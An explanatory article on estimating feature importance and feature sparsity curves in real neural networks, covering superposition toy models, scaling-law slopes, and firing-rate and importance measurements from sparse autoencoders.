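# Estimating feature importance and feature sparsity curves in real neural networks

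## The two curves and why they matter

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers called activations. Much of the research on interpreting neural networks assumes that activations encode features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French" or "this part of the image shows a floppy ear", and that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Features differ in importance, which is how much they help the network, and in sparsity, which is the fraction of inputs where they are absent. For example, a feature present on 1% of inputs has a sparsity of 0.99. Ranking the features from highest to lowest on each measure gives the feature importance curve and the feature sparsity curve.

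Interest in these curves goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks small enough to understand almost completely. They found that importance and sparsity together largely determine which features such a network keeps and how it arranges them. One of the open questions they listed was "Can we estimate the feature importance curve or feature sparsity curve of real models?" They guessed briefly at a method, which would probably involve training models of varying sizes, or with varying amounts of regularization (a penalty during training that discourages, for instance, large activations), observing the losses and how rarely the neurons fire, and "trying to infer something".

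### Superposition and the toy model

The work began with the puzzle of why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and the network can use these to store the extra features. Because the directions overlap, reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also requires that some decoder can recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy, which overlap alone does not guarantee.

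To study superposition under controlled conditions, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is a feature by decree. Feature i equals zero with probability S_i and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

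Column i of the matrix W is the direction that the network gives to feature i, b is an adjustable offset called the bias, and the ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise a weighted squared error, averaged over inputs:

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. Only relative importance matters, because multiplying every weight by the same number rescales the loss without changing the best solution.

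Both curves in this model were assumed rather than measured in a real network. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the experimenters made importance fall as 0.7^i, so the last feature was roughly a thousandth as important as the first. With 80 features and 20 dimensions, they used 0.9^i, which falls more slowly, to allow for the larger number of features. They usually gave every feature in a run the same sparsity.

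Sparsity strongly affected how the networks represented features. In a small example with five features and two dimensions, when the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

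The loss of a simpler version of the network, without the ReLU, shows which forces are at work. It behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more than m features. With a ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets it to zero. Most of the error from interference then occurs when features are active together, which happens much less often as features become rarer. For example, two independent features that are each active on 1% of inputs are both active on one input in ten thousand.

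### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be worked out by hand. Suppose a network has one dimension for two independent features. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I, which is at most 1. Each feature is active with frequency p, and its active values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

One option is to store the first feature exactly and drop the second. The best constant output for the dropped feature is its average value, p/2, and the loss is then its importance times its variance:

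I(p/3 − p²/4)

The other option is to store the two features in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with zero bias. If only one of them is active, the reconstruction is exact. If both are active, which happens on a share p² of inputs, the signals partly cancel, and the network misses each feature by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of that smaller value is 1/6, so the loss is

p²(1 + I)/6

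Storing both features therefore gives a lower loss when p is below 2I/(1 + 2.5I). For two equally important features the threshold is about 0.57, so storing both is better even when each feature is present on half of all inputs. The threshold falls to 0.16 when the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as important. The loss from dropping a feature grows in proportion to p, while the loss from collisions grows in proportion to p², so storing both is better when the features are rare enough, however unimportant the second one is.

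This calculation is simplified because it compares two fixed arrangements, whereas training can choose any weights and biases. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, solved the same case exactly for networks without biases. He found that the best weights can shift smoothly with sparsity, and that when both features are important and common, the network may give them the same direction and so confuse them. The threshold also depends on the values that features take. For features that are either on or off and equally important, Shi and colleagues find that sharing is better below p = 1/2 if the network outputs zero for the dropped feature. If it can output the average instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. The trained networks nevertheless show the same broad pattern. Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to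 10, trained ten networks at each setting, and observed fairly sharp boundaries between dropping the feature, sharing the dimension and giving it the whole dimension.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) likewise derived each feature's share of the available dimensions from its sparsity and importance together, in a related toy model. Separate curves for importance and frequency don't show which importance belongs with which frequency, and the pairing matters. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (2024), Jain gave five features different sparsities in a two-dimensional model. When the most important features were also the most frequent, they tended to get dimensions of their own, but when they were the rarest, every feature that the network stored was in superposition. Jain could not say what combination of importance and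 frequency governs the outcome.

Even when features are equally important, studies disagree about how frequency affects which ones a network represents. Jain found that the network dropped the most frequent features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that frequent features were more likely to be kept, in much larger toy models. The difference probably comes from how dense the data were. Guo and colleagues studied inputs with only a small fraction of features active, which is more plausible for language. Very common features interfere with all the others and take up a lot of the network's capacity.

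### Why the loss does not separate the curves

If a network ignores feature i and outputs zero for it, the feature adds I_i times E[x_i²], the average of its squared value, to the loss. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this equals I_i p_i/3. (Outputting the average instead saves I_i p_i²/4, which is negligible for rare features.) Importance and frequency therefore enter the loss only as a product, and the total loss is the sum of these terms over every feature the network drops, plus the loss from interference among the features it keeps.

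Two very different features can have the same product of importance and frequency. Dropping a feature with importance 1 that occurs on 0.1% of inputs adds about 0.0003 to the loss, and so does dropping one with importance 0.01 that occurs on 10% of them, so an observer could not tell from the loss alone which of the two was missing. In the two-feature calculation, however, the network should store the first, because its frequency is far below its threshold of 0.57, and drop the second, because its frequency is far above its threshold of 0.02.

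The scale of a feature's values also makes its importance ambiguous, because doubling the values and dividing the importance by four leaves the loss unchanged. In a toy model, the experimenter sets both the scale and the importance. A language model's objective trains it to predict text without assigning weights to features, so any claim about feature importance in a language model depends on the choice of proxy.

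The guess in the 2022 paper also included measurements other than the loss, and these help in principle. Elhage and colleagues note that a penalty on the size of the hidden activations removes features below a certain importance. If a rare feature has a dimension to itself, representing it incurs the penalty and avoids error only when the feature is active, so frequency cancels out and the cutoff depends on importance alone. Strengthening the penalty step by step would then remove features in order of importance, and the rise in loss at each step would give the missing frequency. But this works neatly only where features do not share dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues expected that applying such a penalty to real networks would not be trivial.

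Neuron sparsity can be a weak guide to feature sparsity. If a neuron responds to ten unrelated features, each present on 1% of inputs, it fires on almost 10% of inputs, which is almost ten times as often as any one of the features appears. Superposition therefore makes feature sparsity harder to measure, even though knowing feature sparsity would help predict superposition. Toy models avoid this problem because the researchers who build them know the true features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that superposition in real models can't be measured exactly either, because their true features are unknown.

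### What the curves would help to settle

Estimates of the curves would, first, help bound how many features a model can hold. Elhage and colleagues derived a rough ceiling using results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If all n features share the frequency p, the number of dimensions m must be at least some constant times n·p·log(1/p). For a fixed m, making every feature ten times rarer, from 1% to 0.1% of inputs, raises the ceiling on n by a factor of about 6.7. A count of features is therefore of little use without their frequencies. Shi and colleagues go further and argue that "how many features does a model have?" needs reformulating before anyone can answer it, because the number of features a layer can represent, the number a decoder can read out together and the number a network can compute are different.

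A second question on the 2022 list was whether superposition would disappear with enough scale. In the toy models, the answer depends on the assumed tail of the curves. When features are equally important and far outnumber the dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features learned, and the degree of superposition does not change. The outcome is different when the number of features is limited. Guo and colleagues trained models with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input, and found a critical width beyond which the network represents every feature and extra dimensions only spread the same features out. When they let feature frequencies fall off unevenly, the critical width rose, because the rarest features were the last to be represented as width increased.

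Elhage and colleagues often had a less convenient picture in mind, with infinitely many features whose importance tends towards zero. A large enough network might then give any particular feature its own dimension, but it would also keep adding new, less important features. Which picture is closer to real models depends on the two curves. As of September 2026, Shi and colleagues listed the question as open and noted that nobody had derived a general condition on the curves under which superposition would vanish. Liu and colleagues (2025) have used the toy model to explain how the loss of language models falls with width.

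The original motive was safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could argue more convincingly that it contains no mechanism for deliberate deception, for example, and they would be less exposed to dangers they had not thought to look for. The tail of the sparsity curve determines how hard it would be to complete such a list. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models contain information about people as obscure as some of the paper's authors, whose names presumably account for fewer than one in a million tokens (the words or fragments of words that a model reads). If the curve has no end, a complete list is impossible, and the practical question is how much importance lies below whatever cutoff researchers can reach.

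### Power laws and sparse autoencoders

Attempts to estimate the frequency curve usually start from a power law, p_i ∝ i^(−a), in which a feature's frequency falls as a fixed power of its rank. On a log-log plot, this is a straight line with slope −a. It declines much more slowly than 0.7^i, which falls by 30% at every step. The case a = 1 is Zipf's law, under which the second most common word in a text occurs about half as often as the most common, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Many features of a language model presumably track words, names or topics, so Zipf's law is a natural first guess for features too.

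The exponent strongly affects what share of feature occurrences comes from rare features. Among a million features, the top thousand account for about 52% of all occurrences with a = 1 and 99.9% with a = 2. A method that detects only common features would therefore miss a great deal when a = 1 but very little when a = 2.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main tool for finding candidate features in real models. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces their development to the superposition hypothesis, and Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, researchers at Conjecture, tried the method on synthetic data with known features before turning to real activations. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of the model under study. Its encoder takes an activation vector h and computes N numbers, called latents:

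z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

N is the dictionary size and is normally much larger than the dimension of h. The decoder then forms a reconstruction, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec, in which each active latent contributes its own direction. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second pushes most latents to zero on each input, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Some variants instead cap the number of latents active at once.

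Each latent may correspond to a feature of the model, and if it does, its firing rate estimates that feature's frequency. The firing rates of all latents add up to L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Researchers control L0 through λ or the cap, so they partly choose the overall level of the measured frequency curve. The curve's lower end depends on the size of the test sample. A latent counts as dead if it never fires in that sample, so one that fires on one token in a billion would almost certainly look dead in a sample of ten million tokens.

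## Inferring the curves from models of different sizes

The method that Elhage and colleagues guessed at rests on a simple idea. Suppose that all features are equally important, that their frequencies follow a power law with exponent a, and that a model of width m (one whose activations have m dimensions) stores the m most frequent features perfectly and drops the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features:

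L(m) ∝ Σ_{i>m} i^(−a) ≈ m^(−(a−1)) / (a−1)

On a log-log plot of loss against width, this is a straight line with slope −(a−1). Researchers could therefore train models of several widths, measure how steeply the loss falls and add 1 to get a. Doubling the width would cut the loss by 29% if a = 1.5 and by 50% if a = 2. The formula only holds when a is above 1. At a = 1, the loss is proportional to log(n/m), where n is the total number of features, and the plot is curved. If importance also falls with rank, this method gives the exponent of importance times frequency instead of a.

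### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already used this reasoning in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why the loss of language models falls as a power of their size. They assumed that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills and facts, which they called quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters and reduces the loss by the same amount each time it is useful, the reducible loss falls in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −(a−1). They confirmed the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 1.4. As the networks grew, they learned individual tasks abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

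Michaud and colleagues measured a loss exponent of 0.083 across six models from Pythia, a family of open language models. This implies a ≈ 1.08. They also tried to observe the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those with similar loss gradients (the directions in which training would change the parameters). Cluster size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this result is consistent with 1.08, but it is equally consistent with 1.4. The clustering also assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum, but the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute. Finally, quanta are skills rather than directions in activation space, so their exponent may differ from that of features.

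*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the theory to predict loss from model size and the amount of unique training data. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that when a = 1, the value Zipf's law would suggest, the predicted loss exponent is zero, which clearly disagrees with how real models behave.

### What superposition does to the slope

The derivation assumes that a network drops any feature it cannot store separately, which is not true under superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this case in a version of the toy model with equally important features and frequency curves that they chose. They controlled the degree of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With positive weight decay, the networks represented roughly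 as many features as they had dimensions. With negative weight decay, which pushed the length of every feature's vector towards 1, the networks represented all the features, so their vectors had to overlap.

In the largest experiments, networks with widths from 8 to 1,024 stored 10,240 features, whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 1.2, an exponential decline or a linear decline. Under weak superposition, the loss closely matched the total frequency of the dropped features, and only the power-law frequencies produced a power-law loss. In smaller networks that came closest to having no superposition, the loss exponent was about a−1. The proposed method would therefore work on models like these.

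Under strong superposition it fails. The loss exponent was 1.0 ± 0.1 for the power law, 1.01 ± 0.05 for the exponential curve and 0.89 ± 0.05 for the straight line, so three very different frequency curves produced nearly the same slope. Liu and colleagues then varied a from 0 to 2 and found that a simple rule fitted the results:

loss exponent ≈ max{1, 2(a−1)}

The exponent stays near 1 until a reaches about 1.5, and only then starts to depend on the frequencies.

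Doubling the width roughly halves the loss, largely regardless of how often each feature occurs. This is because the error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap between feature directions, which is about 1/m in a model of width m. The squared components of a vector of length 1 along m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Randomly chosen directions have the same average squared overlap, and when there are many more directions than dimensions, no arrangement can make the largest squared overlap much smaller than 1/m.

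Liu and colleagues estimate that only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps this small. Any further features crowd together, and in the worst case their share of the loss is proportional to their total frequency, which falls as m^(−2(a−1)). This explains the second term in the rule, but not why the rule uses the larger exponent. When two power laws are added, the one with the smaller exponent falls more slowly and normally dominates at large widths. They suggest that with steep frequency curves, training concentrates on the most frequent features and leaves mainly the errors from rare ones. However, they present the rule as an observation and cannot predict exactly where the transition occurs. When they trained networks wide enough for m²/2 to exceed the number of features, the exponent again stayed near 1 when a was below 1.5, but for larger values of a it rose less than the rule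 predicts.

The overall level of the loss might still contain information that the slope lacks. Guo and colleagues raise the possibility of using the loss to measure the number of features in natural language, n, indirectly, but the loss depends only weakly on n in their theory. In the fully represented phase, the total loss in their formula is proportional to Ē² log(n/Ē)/m, where Ē is the average number of active features. With ten features active on average, increasing n from 100,000 to a million raises the loss by only 25%, and a 12% increase in Ē would have about the same effect.

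### The slopes of real language models

Liu and colleagues compared their toy model with four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on four text datasets and fitted a power of the width plus a constant for each combination of family and dataset. The constant is needed because text is not fully predictable at any width. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they started from a published exponent of 0.35 for loss against parameter count. The parameter count grew roughly as m^2.52, where m is the width, which implies an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for loss against width.

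If models simply dropped the rarest features, each of these slopes would translate into a value of a:

| Models | Measure of size | Loss exponent | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (Michaud and colleagues) | Parameters | 0.083 | 1.08 |
| Chinchilla | Parameters | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| Chinchilla (Liu and colleagues) | Width | 0.88 | 1.88 |
| OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia (Liu and colleagues) | Width | 0.91 | 1.91 |

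The estimates vary widely even under this one assumption. Chinchilla gives 1.35 if the number of stored features grows in proportion to parameter count, and 1.88 if in proportion to width. The Pythia figure is lower partly because Michaud and colleagues fitted the loss without subtracting a constant, which makes the slope shallower.

Under strong superposition, the slope barely constrains a. The toy model produces an exponent close to 0.91 for any a between 0 and 1.5. In the earlier example of a million features, the thousand most frequent could therefore account for anywhere from 0.1% (a = 0) to 98% (a = 1.5) of all occurrences.

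The evidence favours strong superposition, at least where the model produces its output. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the language model head, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. Every token had a direction of non-zero length, even though the vocabularies are far larger than the models' widths. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m, with considerable scatter. Token frequencies in the four datasets followed a power law with an exponent a close to 1, so dropping the rarest tokens could not produce a loss exponent of 0.91.

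But tokens are only proxies for features. The language model head has one direction per token by design, so it can't be used to count the topics, facts or grammatical properties that a model represents in its other layers. The value of a near 1 came from counting tokens in text, and nobody has shown that it also holds for features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support an interpretation of the head but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Wider models in these families are also deeper, so the slope may partly reflect the benefit of extra layers.

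### The average number of active features

Another approach is to estimate the average number of features active at once. This average equals the sum of the feature frequencies, so it gives the area under the frequency curve but not its shape. An average of ten could come from 1,000 features that each occur on 1% of inputs, or from 100,000 that each occur on 0.01%.

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) gave an early estimate of feature sparsity using sparse coding, a forerunner of SAEs. Like SAEs, sparse coding minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty, here λ times the sum of the coefficients (the strengths assigned to the dictionary's directions). The paper's metric, the normalized loss, is the final value of this objective divided by λ times the average largest coefficient. If reconstruction is perfect and five features are active at equal strength,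 the normalized loss is 5. Weaker features count for less, and reconstruction errors raise the total.

Deng and colleagues checked the metric on synthetic activations with 256 dimensions and 1,024 known features. It tracked the true value, defined as the equivalent number of fully active features, well up to about 20 and then levelled off. Because strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an average active feature counted as half, so a reading of 10 meant about 20 active features. Counting the non-zero coefficients gave figures that were too high. The metric also separated sparse data from three kinds of non-sparse data, though less well with only 64 dimensions, where data with 20 active features looked much like data with no sparse structure.

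Deng and colleagues then applied the metric to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input) of BERT, TinyStories and GPT-type models. The readings were far below those for random Gaussian data and within the range where the metric had proved reliable. They rose with embedding size, but more slowly. Each vocabulary token counts once, however common it is in text, so the readings don't measure how often features occur in ordinary use. To study later layers, Deng and colleagues ran four small BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The number of active features generally rose from the embedding layer towards the middle of the network and fell again near the end.

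The sum does not determine the curve's shape, but it rules out some shapes. No feature can occur on more than 100% of inputs, so a steep power law cannot add up to a large total. In the toy models of Guo and colleagues, with 10,000 features, an average of 50 active features is possible only if a is below 0.70. With a = 1.91, the frequencies add up to at most 1.7, even with infinitely many features. If a typical activation contains even five features, a single power law with that exponent cannot describe the whole frequency curve. The curve could still be that steep among rarer features if it were flatter among the most common ones.

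### Varying regularization and watching neurons

Elhage and colleagues also suggested varying the amount of regularization and observing how rarely neurons fire. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, although their aim was to make models more efficient. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at eight strengths of a penalty on neuron activations. Without the penalty, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a feed-forward layer were active on each token. At the strength they recommend, fewer than 30 were active, and the final loss was within 2% of that of the model trained without the penalty. At the highest strength, the average fell below one and performance suffered.

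All eight models learned from the same kind of text, so any given word or topic was equally common for each model. The roughly thirtyfold drop in neuron activity with almost no change in loss therefore suggests that neuron sparsity depends heavily on the penalty, which makes it an even weaker guide to feature sparsity. Size had a smaller effect. At the recommended penalty, the average number of active neurons fell from 39 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 24 in one with 2 billion, which also trained on four times as much text. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that larger models tend to have sparser activations, but that size alone does not determine sparsity. Neither study recovers a frequency curve, which would require the firing rate of each feature. Cetin and colleagues report averages by layer, token and position,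 and the number of neurons that never fire.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, reversed the procedure: they estimated the importance curve first and used it to predict losses. They trained SAEs on Pythia-410M and defined a latent's importance as its average squared activation. They then trained five models, none wider than Pythia, to imitate its outputs, and assumed that each would keep as many of the most important features as its width allowed. With a fitted scale factor and constant, the predictions matched the five losses closely (R² = 0.993). But a power law in width plus a constant, which uses no information about features and has one more adjustable number, fitted slightly better (R² = 0.998). With only five data points, the close match is weak evidence that the importance curve is right.

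## Firing rates and importance measured with sparse autoencoders

SAEs offer a more direct way to measure the frequency curve. A researcher trains an SAE on one layer of a model, runs the model on new text, and counts the tokens on which each latent is above zero. Dividing each count by the total number of tokens gives that latent's firing rate. Plotting the sorted rates against rank on log-log axes gives an estimated frequency curve.

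### Density histograms

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made early measurements of this kind in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model. They plotted histograms of the latents' firing rates on a log scale, rather than firing rates against rank. Under a power law, each tenfold range of firing rates contains 10^(1/a) times as many latents as the next more frequent range. With a = 1, ten times as many latents would fire on 0.001–0.01% of tokens as on 0.01–0.1%. The histogram would keep rising until it ended at the rarest latents.

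Many of the actual histograms had two peaks. In Bricken and colleagues' example, one peak was near a firing rate of 10⁻⁵ and the other near 10⁻⁷, or one token in ten million. Almost all the latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, and almost none in the rarer group, which they named the "ultralow density cluster". They concluded that this cluster was probably an artifact of training the SAE, and noted that longer training eliminated more of its latents.

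Even without the cluster, the firing rates do not follow a power law, since the number of latents decreases as firing rates drop below the main peak. This decrease may reflect the SAE more than the model. Bricken and colleagues expected rare features to be harder for an SAE to find because the training data contain few examples of them.

### Fitted power laws

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted power laws to the firing rates of three TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents on each token. The SAEs had about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, with k set to 64, 128 and 256. Peter and Søgaard trained them on activations for 50 million tokens from the second layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and measured firing rates on 100,000 new tokens. The fitted exponents ranged from 1.00 to 1.20, with R²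 between 0.868 and 0.887. The power law held approximately in the middle of the curve, but the rarest latents fired much less often than it predicted.

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in open-source SAEs, using a curve with one extra parameter:

p_i ∝ 1/(i + β)^a

For SAEs on GPT-2-sized activations, a was about 1.0 and β about 6.8. The offset β flattens the top of the curve, so the second most frequent latent fires 89% as often as the first, rather than half as often as it would under an unmodified Zipf's law. Some flattening is unavoidable in SAEs with many active latents, because a latent can fire at most once per token. In Peter and Søgaard's largest SAE, 256 latents are active on any given token, and an unmodified Zipf's law would require the most frequent one to fire about 22 times per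 token.

Ayonrinde's curve fitted well overall (R² = 0.982) and very well between ranks 100 and 20,000 (R² = 0.996), but it too overestimated the firing rates of the rarest latents. These R² values are less impressive than they seem, because sorting guarantees a falling curve and many falling curves look fairly straight on a log-log plot.

Ayonrinde tested a "Feature Choice" SAE, in which each latent must fire on a fixed number of tokens in every batch. Setting these quotas by a Zipf distribution instead of making them equal improved the loss recovered by more than 10%. (Loss recovered measures how much of the model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.) This suggests that the uneven firing rates reflect something in the activations, but it does not show that the exponent a is 1 rather than, say, 0.7.

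### Is the steep tail real?

Ordinary sampling noise can't explain the shortfall in Peter and Søgaard's data, even though the test sample has only 100,000 tokens. If firing rates in their largest SAE followed Zipf's law, flattened at the top so that none exceeded 100%, even the rarest latent would fire on about 0.05% of tokens. It would then fire about 50 times in the sample, enough to estimate its rate fairly well if the firings were independent.

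A latent's firings are probably not independent, however. A latent for chess might fire 50 times in one article and not at all in the next thousand. If the test tokens came in passages of 512 tokens, the sample contained only about 200 passages and would have missed many topics. Some of the steep fall could therefore come from the choice of text.

The shortfall seems to persist even with a larger sample. The procedure Ayonrinde describes counts firings over 100 million tokens, a thousand times as many. Ayonrinde attributes the shortfall to training: rarely used latents receive fewer updates, which makes them less useful, so they fire even less and may eventually die. The amount of training data also matters, because a feature present on one token in a million would have appeared only about 50 times in the 50 million tokens that Peter and Søgaard used. The problem is more extreme in very large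 SAEs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an SAE with 34 million latents trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Training can also distort the tail in the other direction by adding rare latents that probably correspond to no feature, as in the ultralow density cluster. The fitted exponents are therefore best read as describing the middle of the curve. True feature frequencies may also fall steeply at the rare end, but these measurements can't distinguish a shortage of rare features from a failure to learn them.

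### Three proxies for importance

The simplest proxy for importance in an SAE is a latent's mean squared activation. If the decoder directions are orthogonal unit vectors, removing a latent increases the reconstruction error by this amount. The proxy therefore corresponds to the toy model's product I_i E[x_i²] with every weight I_i set to 1. It reflects how often and how strongly a latent fires, but not how much the model uses the latent.

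Peter and Søgaard found exponents of 1.03 to 1.27 for mean squared activation (R² between 0.741 and 0.857), again with a steeper tail. These are close to the exponents for frequency, so much of this "importance curve" may just reflect frequency. Activation strength does add some information, because when they kept only the top-ranked latents, ranking by mean squared activation gave better reconstructions than ranking by frequency. But mean squared activation is a limited proxy for importance, since a model may depend heavily on a direction in which its activations are small. Sarkar and Deka's importance curve has the same limitation because it used the same proxy.

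*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) instead used each latent's share of the total activation. It summarised the shares as an "effective" number of features, defined as the exponential of their entropy. This equals the number of latents if all the shares are equal and is lower if a few latents dominate. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active, but the effective number was 5,600. A pure power law would need an exponent of about 0.8 to produce that number, whereas Zipf's law (an exponent of 1) would give only about 1,200. (A figure in the paper gives an effective number of 10,000, which would imply an exponent of about 0.7.) The choice of proxy, model and SAE can thus change the apparent slope considerably.

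A second proxy is the effect of removing a latent. The researcher subtracts the latent's contribution from the activations, runs the rest of the model, and records how its predictions change. Bricken and colleagues suggested one might formalise feature importance as a feature's independent contribution to the loss. This is closer to what importance ought to mean, but it still differs from I_i. If two latents carry similar information, removing either one may do little damage. Removal can even help, whereas the weight I_i is never negative. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026), removal raised the probability of the model's top prediction 46% of the time.

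Noël sampled 300 latents from each of nine SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google's collection for its Gemma 2 models, and measured the effect of removing each one. The top 5% of latents accounted for 36% to 73% of the total effect. If the effects followed a power law, these shares would correspond to exponents of roughly 0.8 to 1.3. Unlike mean squared activation, these effects do not automatically grow with frequency, because Noël measured them at tokens where the latent fired strongly. But a few latents dominated each sample. In one comparison, leaving out one of 240 latents reduced a ratio of variances from 42 to 7, so samples of this size can't determine the shape of the curve.

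The results also depend on where and how one measures. In six small SAEs that Noël trained, the choice of token accounted for 67% of the variance in removal effects, more than the choice of latent and SAE combined. Removing a frequent latent also tends to change the activations more, with a median change of 14.8 for the most frequent tenth of latents and 3.6 for the rarest tenth. Noël found that the rarest latents in a trained SAE had smaller effects than equally rare latents in a random SAE (a ratio of 0.68), but larger effects after dividing by the size of the change in activations (1.69). The toy model has the same ambiguity of scale.

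Removing latents one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients, the third proxy. Gradient attribution multiplies a latent's activation by the sensitivity of the output to a small change along the latent's direction. One backward pass gives estimates for all the latents. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this on four combinations of model and SAE. Where removing a latent had some effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases. A linear regression of the output on the latent's activation was right in only 17–35%. However, the gradient describes small changes, so it can misjudge the effect of removing a strongly active latent.

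Guo, Li and Chen also prove, more generally, that statistics about activations and outputs on ordinary text do not always determine the effect of removing a latent, because two models could respond identically to all the observed inputs but differently to the altered activations. Firing rates and mean squared activations are such statistics, so no formula based on them alone is guaranteed to recover removal effects.

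No study appears to have plotted the effect of removing each latent in an SAE, which would be the closest available equivalent of an importance curve. Bricken and colleagues published the effects of removing each of their latents on example texts, but did not combine them into a curve. Gradient attribution would greatly reduce the compute needed to calculate these effects for large dictionaries.

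### Tests with known features

Synthetic data let researchers check an SAE's latents against the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features, of which 34 were active on average. Some features tended to occur together, and others formed hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents and tested how well each latent detected the feature it matched best.

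Two measures from this test determine the error in the firing rate. Recall is the share of a feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Together they give

firing rate = p_i × recall / precision

The firing rate is correct only if precision and recall are equal. The best SAEs reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear classifiers trained on the true labels. For example, a recall of 0.80 and a precision of about 0.98 would give an F1 of 0.88 and a firing rate 18% too low. An error of that size hardly matters on a plot that spans several powers of ten, and if it were the same at every rank, it would not change the value of a.

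A latent for Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' model shows both kinds of error. Of the tokens on which it fired, 81% were in Arabic script, but the share ranged from 25% for its weakest activations to 98% for strong ones. It also did not fire on some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", where another latent fired instead.

The greater difficulty is that most features cannot have a latent of their own, because there are only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect SAEs on real language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. They scored individual latents but did not compare the whole curve of firing rates with the true frequency curve, although their benchmark would allow it.

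Bereska and colleagues tested their measure of the effective number of features on 100 toy models, each with 20 features whose importance fell as 0.7^i, where i is the feature's index. The SAE estimates correlated with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights (r = 0.94). But this validates only a single summary number, and curves with many different shapes could produce the same number.

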